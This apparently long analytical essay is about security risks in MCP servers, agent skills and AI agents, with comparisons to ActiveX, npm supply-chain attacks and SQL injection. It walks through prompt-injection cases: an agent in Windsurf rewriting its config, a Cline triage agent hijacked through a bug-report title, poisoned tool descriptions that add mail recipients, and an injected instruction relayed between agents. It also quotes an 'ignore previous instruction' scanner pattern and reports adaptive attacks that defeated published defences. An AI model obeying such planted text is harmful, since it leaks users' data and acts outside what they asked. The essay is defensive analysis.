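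OX Security found many products that let outsiders change it. Its researchers ran commands on six live services with paying customers. TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* adds that they found more than 915 copies of LangFlow, IBM's tool for building AI workflows, open to the internet, and that a stranger could take over the underlying server without logging in. The researchers also submitted a harmless test entry to eleven public catalogues of MCP servers. Nine published it, but GitHub's catalogue rejected it.

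Code editors with built-in agents were vulnerable in a different way. Hidden instructions on a web page could lead the agent to propose a change to the settings file. Most editors asked the developer to approve the change, but Windsurf made it and ran the command without asking.

The report's headline numbers are less reliable than these findings. The 150 million figure is a count of software downloads, not vulnerable machines, and 200,000 is OX Security's upper estimate of vulnerable installations. OX Security found about 7,000 publicly accessible servers. The report lists ten affected products with official vulnerability numbers, although two share a number, apparently by mistake. Three of the ten had been patched by the time of publication.

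Anthropic said the behaviour was expected. In a reply that ITPro quotes in *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, it said it did not consider the report "a valid security vulnerability" because the user has to approve the change to the file. That answer applies to most of the editors, but not to Windsurf or the web services where the attacker filled in the setting. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with locally launched servers, and left developers responsible for securing them. TechTalks reports that Microsoft and LangChain, a company whose software many agents use, also called the behaviour intended.

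Abderrahmane Smimite, whose company makes the compliance software CISO Assistant, argued in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that OX Security had put the blame in the wrong place. Smimite located the flaw in applications that accept a command from an untrusted source, and thought that calling this "the core of MCP" was an overstatement. The affected products were all applications that launch servers, and Smimite's own MCP server had no setting an attacker could use. This argument is correct but incomplete. The code that launches servers is also part of the official kits, in the half that applications use, so Anthropic could make it safer for everyone at once.

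OX Security proposed that the kits accept only commands from an approved list. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who led the research, suggested to TechTalks that developers who needed to run arbitrary commands could enable them with a clearly named setting. This would not make MCP less useful to most developers, and Anthropic's reply does not explain why it would be a bad idea.

In May 2026, a blogger writing as windshock argued that remote procedure calls are a better precedent for cases like these than plug-ins. A remote procedure call is a request from one program for another, often on a different computer, to run a particular function. Java's version, RMI, let programs send each other complex objects, and an attacker could build an object that ran code when the receiving program unpacked it. In windshock's view, MCP repeats the mistake by treating configuration as harmless data, even though the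 configuration determines what the computer will run. The post also names other precedents, including security programs that trusted any request from the same computer.

The comparison is partly literal. MCP's messages use a format called JSON-RPC, in which RPC stands for "remote procedure call", and COM also relied on remote procedure calls to work between computers. In August 2003 the Blaster worm exploited a flaw in that part of Windows to infect machines without their owners clicking on anything.

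ActiveX usually needed a person's approval, so its history is informative about prompts. Attacks on remote procedure calls, such as Blaster, often succeed with nobody present because a program accepts a request it should have refused. The remedy is to check who is calling and accept only expected input. In 2017, for example, Oracle gave Java a filter that lets developers list the kinds of object a program will accept. OX Security's approved list of commands works the same way and would have prevented the attacks on LangFlow more directly than a sandbox.

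Windshock goes too far in claiming that MCP's real risk is not prompt injection. In LayerX's demonstration, the user had installed two legitimate extensions, and a calendar event was enough to trigger their misuse without anyone changing the configuration. In the attack on Windsurf, prompt injection changed the configuration. Remote procedure calls are the better analogy for servers and web services that accept commands from strangers, and ActiveX for what happens on a personal computer after the user has agreed to something.

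### What engineers knew in 1995

Newman saw one important difference between Windows 95 and AI agents. In 1995, engineers already knew how to design a secure operating system, and Microsoft's problem was moving its users and their applications onto one. But nobody knows how to make an agent secure by design, "even in principle".

The first half of this is truer than the essay suggests. Windows NT went on sale in 1993, before Windows 95, although Newman describes it as a response to Windows 95's weaknesses. Microsoft then sold the secure and insecure designs at the same time, and home users mostly bought the insecure one because it ran their old programs and games.

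However, Windows NT would not have solved the problem with ActiveX. It protected users from each other and the system from ordinary users, but it did not protect a person's files from programs that person had started. An ActiveX control on NT could still read every document its user could read. Preventing this required confining individual programs, which Java's applets attempted in 1995 and browsers did successfully only much later. The claim that "secure designs were known" is true, but engineers still needed years to work out confinement, the part that mattered most for downloaded code.

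Most of that work now carries over to MCP servers, which an operating system can confine like any other program. Microsoft's containers do this with well-understood methods, so Newman's pessimism doesn't apply here.

It does apply to the model that reads the invitation. Newman acknowledges in a footnote that researchers have built agents that resist prompt injection, but adds that their methods either restrict what the agent can do or only make attacks harder. The first kind amounts to a secure design, so "even in principle" is a little too strong. Users also lost some freedom when they moved to Windows NT, but once developers had adapted their programs, people could write letters and fill in spreadsheets as before. An agent that isn't allowed to act on what it reads in an email can't do much of what people want it to do. Confining the agent to a sandbox is no substitute either, because the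 sandbox has to allow the tools that the user's task requires.

When Newman wrote the essay, nobody seemed to be seriously attacking agents. The only real cases Newman knew of were research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them, and a Google security manager called prompt-injection attacks "exceedingly rare". This did not surprise Newman, because viruses had not become a serious problem until ten to fifteen years after the first personal computers. Newman predicted that attacks on agents would become a serious problem sooner than that.

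By the end of September 2025, researchers had found an MCP server that secretly copied its users' emails to an outside address. It was the kind of malicious program Delimarsky had warned about, and it did not involve prompt injection. In February 2026 an attacker released an unauthorised version of the coding assistant Cline, which installed OpenClaw on the computers of people who downloaded it. Days earlier, the researcher Adnan Khan had described how instructions in the title of a bug report could take over the agent that sorted Cline's bug reports and expose the credentials for publishing new versions. The attacker appears to have used this weakness. In October, Millward referred in passing to "multiple publicly disclosed rogue agent hacks" as a reason for users to want containers.

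LayerX and OX Security reported no victims of the flaws they found, so the best-documented parallels with ActiveX are still demonstrations, like McLain's Exploder. The attack through Cline is closer to what Newman feared, because it seems to have started when an agent read text and followed the instructions in it.

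## September 2025: the comparison with npm and PyPI packages

Programmers build much of their software from packages, code that other people have written and put in a public registry. JavaScript programmers mostly use npm, and Python programmers use PyPI. Many MCP servers are npm or PyPI packages too. On 25 September 2025 the security company Koi reported that one of these servers, postmark-mcp, was copying its users' outgoing email to its author.

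Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies, including receipts and password resets. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing an MCP server on GitHub when another developer copied the code and uploaded it to npm under the same name, according to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025). Koi found that the copy worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every message to an outside address. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. Copies that people had already installed continued to forward mail.

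A careful user could easily have been fooled. The developer's GitHub profile had a photo and a steady record of work, and the same account had 31 other npm packages (The Hacker News, 2025). Postmark said it had never published its own MCP server on npm, so users had no official npm package to compare with the copy.

The number of victims is unknown. Koi assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and estimated that 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi admitted this was guesswork, and it sells a product that blocks such packages. The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total, and dated the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. By those dates, the 15 good versions came out over about two days, whereas Koi wrote of a tool that can be legitimate "for months".

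Many of those downloads were probably automated. As npm's *numeric precision matters* explains, the registry counts every copy it sends out, including copies for mirrors and for robots that analyse new packages. In *Download pumping*, the security company Tenable reports that each new version of its unused test packages drew about 135 downloads. The last version listed in ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* is 1.0.18, and eighteen versions at Tenable's rate would give about 2,400 downloads, more than the package ever had. The download count is therefore no evidence of hundreds of victims. This doesn't prove that nobody installed postmark-mcp, because Tenable ran its test in 2026, when there may have been more robots.

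The attack was real, and OSV's public malware record *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) lists the package as stealing email from version 1.0.16 onwards. The attack did not need prompt injection, and the same method would have worked in an ordinary email library.

### Ten years of attacks on npm

Commentators on MCP usually describe npm's history as a series of escalating incidents. *Smarter Models, Dumber Security*, a June 2026 essay by Manveer Chawla (writing as manveerc), does this too, starting with an accident. In March 2016 the programmer who wrote left-pad, eleven lines of code that pad text with spaces, removed it from npm after a quarrel over another package's name. Thousands of projects that depended on it, often without their developers' knowledge, stopped building.

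Deliberate attacks followed. In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream no longer had time for it and handed it to a volunteer, who added code to steal from a particular bitcoin wallet. In 2021 an attacker took over the account behind ua-parser-js and published versions that mined cryptocurrency and stole passwords. In January 2022 the author of colors.js sabotaged his own package with an endless loop. Chawla notes that these last packages had tens of millions of weekly downloads.

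npm acquired several defences over these years. A lock file records the exact version of every package in a project, with a fingerprint of its contents, so that the next installation gets the same code. The command `npm audit` compares a project's packages with a list of known flaws. Since 2023 a package can also carry provenance, a signed record of who built it and from which source code. Provenance would have helped with an attack like the one on ua-parser-js, because someone who has only stolen a password can't produce a record from the project's own build system.

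A worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm in September 2025, the same week that postmark-mcp appeared. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access tokens. If it found an npm token, it published infected versions of that developer's packages, and it spread to more than 500 packages this way. GitHub, which owns npm, announced stricter login rules and promoted trusted publishing, in which a project's automated release process gets a short-lived token for each release, so there is no permanent token to steal. Semgrep pointed out that these measures would not stop people from installing an unofficial package like postmark-mcp.

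Attackers then went after the release process. On 11 May 2026 they published 84 malicious package versions under the name of TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools, and the worm they used spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the main standard for provenance, describes three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. One of TanStack's automated checks ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges.
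2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release process also relied on.
3. When the next release started, it loaded the altered files. They read the short-lived token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish to npm directly.

The malicious packages carried valid provenance, which correctly named TanStack's repository and release process. The security company StepSecurity concluded that provenance identifies the process that made a package but can't show whether that process was working as intended (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*).

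SLSA accepts this, but disputes reports that the packages met Level 3 of its standard. At Level 3, a build must not be able to alter another build's cache or reach the signing credentials, and npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but the distinction is fair because the isolation Level 3 requires would have blocked the second step. SLSA also suggests a simple alert for packages published during failed runs, since both release runs that published malicious packages ended in failure.

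In July 2026, an attacker put malicious code into the source repository of AsyncAPI, a set of tools for describing how programs exchange messages. Datadog Security Labs traced the code from there through the project's own release process into npm. Better isolation alone would not have prevented this. ReversingLabs reports that the malicious packages passed provenance checks. They were bound to pass, because the system had built exactly what was in the repository.

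### Is MCP where npm was in 2015?

Chawla compares MCP's security to npm's "circa 2015", with "no package signing, no sandboxing, no runtime isolation between servers". The date is imprecise because npm still doesn't run packages in a sandbox, so MCP is no further behind in that respect than npm is now. An MCP server published on npm can also use all of npm's current defences. But many setup guides have the user's application fetch a server by name, without a fixed version or a lock file.

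The comparison is useful for predicting attacks. If MCP follows npm, attackers will publish impostors of well-known servers, take over honest maintainers' accounts, and use updates to turn trusted servers malicious. Chawla's essay shows little foresight here, because it treats confirmed attacks as still to come, although Koi had reported postmark-mcp nine months earlier. Invariant Labs showed more foresight when it warned in April 2025, five months before postmark-mcp turned malicious, that a server could do so after the user had approved it. However, Invariant Labs had in mind changes to tool descriptions, and postmark-mcp changed only its code.

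Impersonation has continued. In June 2026 Amazon's malware scanner found an npm package called `mcp-server-postgres`, which imitated the official MCP server for the Postgres database. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), it sent out details of the computer it was installed on. A month later OSV's *MAL-2026-6922* (2026) recorded a similar package, `mcp-server-pg`, which collected usernames, developers' email addresses and other identifying details. Both packages ran their code during installation, before any agent could have read a tool description. Stealing these details is less serious than stealing the contents of a mailbox, but they could help an attacker choose targets.

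Similar package names make this kind of attack easy. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) found 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only in additions such as "-mcp" and "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Most are probably honest attempts to connect the same service, but a user can't tell from the name which one is official. Catalogues have not offered much protection either. OX Security submitted a test entry to eleven of them, and nine accepted it.

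The evidence for hijacked maintainers is more indirect. Li and Gao collected 67,057 entries from six catalogues and found 212 that linked to deleted GitHub accounts and another 304 that linked to renamed ones. Anyone could register the old account names and put a different program behind the existing catalogue entries. They also found five working GitHub tokens in setup examples that server owners had posted publicly. They showed that these servers could be hijacked, but did not report that anyone had done it.

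The confirmed hijackings have mostly hit software around MCP servers. *The Boring Attack That Will Actually Get You* (Jellick, 2026) describes a chain of them from March 2026. Attackers used stolen credentials to alter a component of Trivy, a tool that scans software for flaws, and the altered component stole secrets from projects that ran it. One of these projects was LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program use many different language models, and a malicious version of the package stole keys and passwords. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the malicious version while testing an MCP plugin that depended on LiteLLM. The plugin's author may have been blameless, as may the developers whose projects broke when left-pad was removed from npm.

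Updates are the hardest to judge. *Same Name, Different Server* compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry and found that 40.6% had silently changed their description or network address at least once while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these changes reworded the registry entry, which is not the tool description that the model reads. The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. The study's author, Obada Kraishan, thinks most of these moves were routine. But neither the registry nor the user's application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and the application isn't notified of either.

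Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of having serious weaknesses. Kraishan suggests that both may come from careless maintenance. Among the 14,353 servers whose code Kraishan scanned, a server's number of GitHub stars had almost no correlation with the number of faults the scanner found, so popularity, which many users rely on, was a poor guide.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

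The largest attack of this kind so far involved skills rather than MCP servers. A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, often with scripts, that an agent uses to do a task. ClawHub is the main public catalogue of skills for the agent OpenClaw, and at the start of 2026 anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there.

Koi started auditing ClawHub in late January and announced on 1 February that it had found a coordinated campaign. By 5 February the security company Antiy had counted at least 1,184 malicious skills from twelve accounts, 677 of them from one account, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

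Estimates of the share of malicious skills vary widely. *ASTELD* (2026) gives Koi's first count as 341 of 2,857 skills, or 12%, and a later count by the security company Bitdefender as at least 824 of more than 10,700, or about 8%. Outside this campaign the share seems to be much lower. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious by watching what they did. So ClawHub's figures reflect a large number of uploads from a few accounts to a poorly guarded catalogue, and shouldn't be applied to skills in general.

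*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, many recovered from old versions of the files after the catalogue had removed them. Two accounts had published 81% of them. In 86.3%, the attack was a fake dependency, a program the skill claimed to need. One skill for Google Workspace, for example, listed `openclaw-agent` as a prerequisite and told the reader to download and run it. Attackers also copied code from earlier attacks. A skill called `math-calculator` contained the same remote-control code as a malicious PyPI package, with only the attacker's address changed.

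It is debatable whether these attacks support the comparison with npm. ASTELD considers the campaign a new class of threat, because a skill can do harm through natural-language instructions alone and a code scanner may find nothing in it. Guo and colleagues report that prompt injection was nearly absent from the 703 skills. Yet their example of prompt injection is the Google Workspace skill with its fake prerequisite, which belongs to the most common type in their collection. The disagreement is partly about definitions. An agent or its user followed a written instruction, but that instruction led to ordinary malware, which did the stealing. A sandbox or virus scanner could still catch that malware.

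OpenClaw added the virus scanner VirusTotal after the campaign. Guo and colleagues tested twelve configurations of skill scanners on the 703 real skills and on 3,214 others they generated to cover many more kinds of attack. VirusTotal came near the top on the real skills and near the bottom on the full set, so it detects attacks like past ones but misses many others. The best scanner for malicious code in skills caught 98.4% of it but did badly on prompt injection. Some tools from outside the field caught many attacks by flagging nearly everything, including 3,979 of 4,000 harmless skills in one case. The generated attacks can't be used to predict what criminals will do next, but a scanner that does well only on last winter's campaign is weak protection against a new one.

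### What scans for poisoned descriptions found

Researchers have also searched MCP servers for tool poisoning, which has no close equivalent on npm. Hasan and colleagues found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers in an early study, which *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) and Chawla both cite. Later results range from none to 11%.

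| Scan | What it examined | Flagged for poisoned descriptions | How far to trust the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | 5.5% | Chawla warns of possible false positives |
| Li and Gao | About 31,000 entries in four catalogues | 18 | The researchers read them, and most were demonstrations |
| *Same Name, Different Server* | Source code of 14,353 servers | 0 | Misses disguised wording |
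| Padilla | 414 running servers | 47, or 11% | Padilla has not yet checked the method against labelled examples |

These scans can't all be measuring the same thing. Li and Gao, for example, searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instruction" and for tags meant to get the model's attention, such as "important". One description they caught, for a tool that lists emails, had an instruction under an "important" tag to call a second tool afterwards to remove the message from the inbox. The instruction seems to have been honest. Tool descriptions are supposed to contain instructions for the model, so a scanner that looks for instructions will find them in harmless servers. Searching only for the crudest phrases will miss a politely worded attack.

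Scanners also make mistakes about code. Kraishan checked 294 of the census scanner's alarms by hand and judged 56% correct, but only 7 of the 42 for command injection. A single rater did the checks, but the results are a good reason to distrust any scan that reports unchecked alarms as findings. Li and Gao's scanner for flaws in code did much better, with 4 false alarms among 41 servers checked.

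Scanners also miss attacks. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested Invariant Labs' scanner, mcp-scan, on 120 malicious servers built for the study, covering twelve kinds of attack. It caught four, all with poisoned descriptions. The total is low partly because mcp-scan looks mainly at text, while many of the other attacks were in the servers' code or setup. A more serious problem is that mcp-scan has to start a server to read its descriptions, so any malicious startup code can run before the scan finishes.

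On this evidence, tool poisoning is much rarer among published servers than the attention to it suggests. Li and Gao found mostly teaching examples, and Kraishan found no overt cases. The attacks that have reached users, such as postmark-mcp and the ClawHub campaign, look much more like those on npm.

### A tool description works before anyone uses the tool

This supports the people who see MCP servers mainly as software from strangers. Anthropic took that view when it told users to treat the servers like any other third-party software. Craig Jellick, vice-president of engineering at Obot AI, went further in the 2026 slides, telling developers to be "much more worried about supply chain security" than about novel attacks on AI. Jellick cites four real attacks, none of which depended on prompt injection: postmark-mcp, Trivy, LiteLLM and a hijacked release of Axios, a widely used JavaScript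 library. But past cases can't show that novel attacks on AI will stay rare, and Obot AI sells a gateway for controlling MCP servers.

Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs had taken the opposite view in April 2025, in the Hacker News discussion of Cross's post. Beurer-Kellner thought that package managers should vet servers that run on the user's machine, and that the special problem with MCP was the shared context window, which lets an untrusted server interfere with a trusted one. One reader objected that a server on the user's machine can already read the user's secret keys, so the complaint was no different from those about npm. Another replied that the attack in question came from a remote server, which can't read those keys.

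Chawla argues that a malicious npm package has to run before it can do harm, whereas a malicious tool description affects the agent as soon as the user connects the server. This is roughly right, but npm packages can run code during installation, as `mcp-server-postgres` did, without any program ever using them. An MCP server also has to run, or at least answer a request, to deliver its descriptions, though they can then affect the agent without anyone calling the tool.

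In the calendar-and-mail example, suppose first that the mail server is an impostor like postmark-mcp. The user asks for a message to a colleague, and the model writes a correct `send_mail` call. The application shows the call to the user, who checks the address and approves. The server then adds its author's address as a recipient. Neither the user nor the model made an error, and a more careful model would not have helped.

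Now suppose that the mail server is genuine and the calendar server is malicious. The calendar server runs on its author's machine and can't access the laptop. Its description of `list_events` includes an instruction to send all outgoing mail to a certain address as well, supposedly to keep the calendar up to date. The user again asks for a message to a colleague. The model never calls `list_events`, but it has read the description and may add the extra address to its `send_mail` call. If it does, the genuine mail server delivers the message to both addresses. The attacker gets the same email as before, although neither server contains malicious code.

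npm's defences work differently in the two cases. Pinning, which means staying on a fixed version, would protect a user who had chosen one of postmark-mcp's first 15 versions. It does less against the calendar server because a remote server has no package to pin. The application would have to keep a fingerprint of each description and ask the user again when one changed, which mcp-scan can do. If the description was malicious on the first day, the fingerprint only preserves it. The public registry can't help with this comparison because it doesn't store tool descriptions at all, as Kraishan found.

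Signing is strongest against impostors. According to SLSA, an attacker who copies a project can't produce provenance from the original project's repository. This protects users only if they, or a tool acting for them, know which repository to expect and refuse anything else. But the calendar server isn't an impostor, and its author could validly sign the malicious description.

Scanning can help in both cases. Koi says its software flagged postmark-mcp because the new version behaved differently. A tool description is much shorter than a program and in plain language, so a person or another model can read all of it. But Beurer-Kellner mentioned a serious obstacle, which is that a server can offer different tools to different users, so it could show a scanner a clean description and its target a malicious one.

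Delaying installation also gives scanners time to detect malicious packages. Tenable recommends waiting three or four days before installing a new version, because researchers usually catch malicious packages within a couple of days. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told ReversingLabs that delaying updates often creates more risk than it prevents, since most updates are legitimate and many fix flaws. A four-day wait would not have been long enough for postmark-mcp, because Koi published its report eight days after the malicious version came out.

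Asking the user to confirm each message doesn't stop the fake mail server, because it adds its address after the user approves. Confirmation could work against the calendar server, because the extra address is in the call that the application shows. But the user has to read the address, and many will have turned the prompts off by then.

Sandboxes, the best defence in the ActiveX comparison, don't stop either attack. The fake mail server has to be able to send mail, and its blind copies leave through Postmark's own service like any other message. Jellick's advice to run no MCP servers locally would keep malicious code off the laptop, but a remote server would still have access to every email it sent.

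Chawla mainly proposes isolating each server's descriptions and results, so that the calendar server can't influence how the assistant uses the mail server. That would protect the message to the colleague, which requires only the mail tools. Isolation is harder for the reminder about Thursday's meeting, because the assistant has to take the room and guest list from the calendar server and use them in the mail server. A disclosure at the end names Arcade as a supplier of software with the protections the essay recommends, so the advice is not disinterested.

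Even a perfect check of every package and description would not catch the stranger's invitation, because it reaches the model through an uncompromised calendar server. Chawla points out that nobody can record the fingerprint of a tool's response before the response exists.

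## December 2025: the objection that natural-language input breaks the analogies

In May 2024, six months before Anthropic released MCP, Bruce Schneier described the weakness behind the stranger's invitation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, described it in more detail in December 2025. Both compared language models with older systems that mistook data for instructions, and both doubted that the fix for those systems would work for language models. If they are right, the histories of ActiveX and npm can help defend against malicious programs but not against malicious text.

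### Telephone lines that carried voices and commands together

Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* describes the American telephone network of the 1960s. AT&T's equipment controlled calls with tones sent along the same line as the callers' voices. Anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could make free calls, and John Draper noticed that a plastic whistle from a box of Cap'n Crunch cereal produced the right note. Others imitated the tones that signalled falling coins or the tones used by repair equipment.

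AT&T could change its tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, and each measure stopped some tricks. But callers could find new tricks as long as voices and commands shared a line. Redesigning the switches solved the problem. Signalling System 7 (SS7), which became a standard in the 1980s, sends commands on a separate channel, so whistling into the phone no longer controls anything.

SS7 had a different weakness. It treated every company connected to the command channel as trusted, and people who gained access to that channel later used it to track phones and intercept text messages. A separate command channel therefore helps only if outsiders can't send commands through it.

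Schneier saw the same mixture of data and commands in language models. For example, an assistant that handles email might receive a message telling it to forward the three most interesting emails to a stranger and then delete them. Developers can block a particular attack, but not its endless variations. A separate channel for commands is hard to add because people want what a model reads to change what it does. Schneier expected piecemeal defences like AT&T's early ones, but also predicted that a researcher would eventually separate data from commands.

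One reader objected that human assistants can be tricked too. Schneier replied that people have had millennia to learn what mistakes human assistants make, but have hardly begun to learn what mistakes AI makes. Because humans can also be tricked, some commentators consider phishing a closer analogy than the telephone.

Schneier returned to the subject with Barath Raghavan in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security in January 2026. They call prompt injection unsolvable in one place, but elsewhere they say nobody knows whether a model could be immune while reading trusted and untrusted text through one channel. The second statement is easier to defend. They also suggest that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure. An agent at a drive-through restaurant could be fast and secure if it only took food orders and referred everything else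 to a manager.

### The NCSC's argument from SQL injection

SQL is the language in which most programs give commands to a database. Suppose a website lets visitors search a guest list by name. A careless programmer pastes whatever the visitor types into the middle of an SQL command. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL can then end the name early and add a command, which the database will run. This is SQL injection, and a parameterised query prevents it:

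```
query = "SELECT * FROM guests WHERE name = ?"
database.execute(query, [typed_name])
```

The first line fixes the command and uses a question mark to hold a place for the visitor's text. The second line supplies that text separately, and the database treats it only as a name to look for. Whatever the visitor types, the worst result is a search for a guest with that name.

The NCSC's technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explained why developers can't do the same for a language model. The argument has five steps:

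1. A database handles instructions and data differently. It carries out the first, and it stores the second or uses it in a query.
2. SQL injection happens when a program blurs this difference. A parameterised query restores it, which removes the cause.
3. A language model has no such difference to restore. It takes all the text so far and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one.
4. Developers can mark some text as data, train the model to give instructions priority, or try to detect attacks. But these methods lay a distinction over a technology that doesn't have one, so prompt injection may never have a complete cure.
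5. Developers should therefore treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". They can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains, it may be a poor use for a language model.

The third step is a convincing argument that nothing in a model's construction guarantees it will ignore an instruction in a calendar invitation, but it is little evidence of how often the model will follow one. A model could still ignore such instructions almost every time, as a sensible human assistant does, even though the assistant also reads requests and documents in the same way. David C mostly avoids claiming more than the argument supports, writing that there is "a good chance" of never having a proper cure.

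David C also warns in the post that prompt injection could cause a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, if developers add AI to most applications without planning for it. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of data leaks led to safer defaults, and SQL injection is now rare in websites, but it can still be very damaging. In 2023 criminals used it against the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations.

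Parameterised queries existed well before 2010, so the wave came while programmers were neglecting a fix they already had. They have no such fix for agents, which resembles Newman's point about Windows 95. The warning is hard to test because it gives no date or scale. The attack on Cline two months later fits the warning, but it is only one case.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tested the methods in the fourth step two months before the NCSC's post, which links to it. The paper covered twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Their developers had typically tested them against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else.

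The researchers' attacks therefore repeated a cycle of writing a text, trying it on the defended model, scoring the result and revising the text. One automated version used the model's internal calculations to guide the changes. Another trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success, and a third had a language model rewrite the most promising texts. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition to break the defences.

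Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time. Two of them change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off untrusted text from trusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks had succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters that try to recognise malicious text let through over 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

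A cleverer defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool calls both times, MELON flags the tool results as containing an instruction. Attacks designed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and attacks designed with that knowledge succeeded 95% of the time. People were still better than the automated search. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

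These percentages don't give the chance that one malicious invitation will work. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked filters they could see a confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger sending a calendar invitation can't. Some of the defences were designed against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. But the study shows that a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence, because filters stop unsophisticated attacks.

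All twelve defences were designed to stop the model from following malicious text or to detect when it had. None fixed in advance which tools the model could use.

### Building the separation outside the model

David C most strongly recommends limits of that kind, meaning safeguards in ordinary software that restrict the system's actions whatever the model reads. The post cites CaMeL, a 2025 system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, and a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes six ways to build an agent, on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

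They doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably secure with current language models. Each of their patterns gains security by giving up some of the agent's freedom:

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Answering questions about what it found |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Changing the plan because of something it read |
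| Map-reduce | Separate models each read one document and return something simple, such as yes or no | Passing on free text from the documents |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text | Letting the planner see that text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Improvising when the data is unexpected |
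| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request once the model has turned it into an action | Referring back to the request |

One of their examples is close to the calendar-and-mail assistant. A user asks the model to email today's schedule to their boss, and the model plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send the email. Malicious text in the calendar can't add a recipient or a third call, but it can still rewrite the email.

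CaMeL combines the dual-LLM and code patterns. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. If Thursday has only one meeting, the program for the room reminder might look like this in simplified form:

```
event = list_events("Thursday")
room = quarantined_model("Find the room number", event)
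send_mail(to=event.guests, body="Reminder: " + room)
```

An instruction in the invitation now reaches only the quarantined model, which can't search the mailbox but can return a false answer, such as the wrong room or a misleading link. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. The policy might forbid sending private data to anyone not entitled to read it. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of test tasks for agents.

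This is much like a parameterised query, because the program is fixed before the stranger's text arrives and the text can only fill a placeholder in it. So the NCSC's argument holds for the model itself, but developers can build something close to the SQL remedy around the model.

CaMeL makes agents considerably less useful. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on 112 professional tasks, with and without CaMeL in each agent. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. To get reasonable results, the researchers had to add the format of every output to the tool descriptions. The loss seems to shrink as models improve, but 13 points is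 still a lot for a company choosing between a safer agent and a more useful one.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents pass work to each other, as they do under A2A, even if each agent follows CaMeL's rules. In their demonstration, the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both treated the instruction as data. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messaging. The third agent took the entire request as instructions from its user and sent the extra email.

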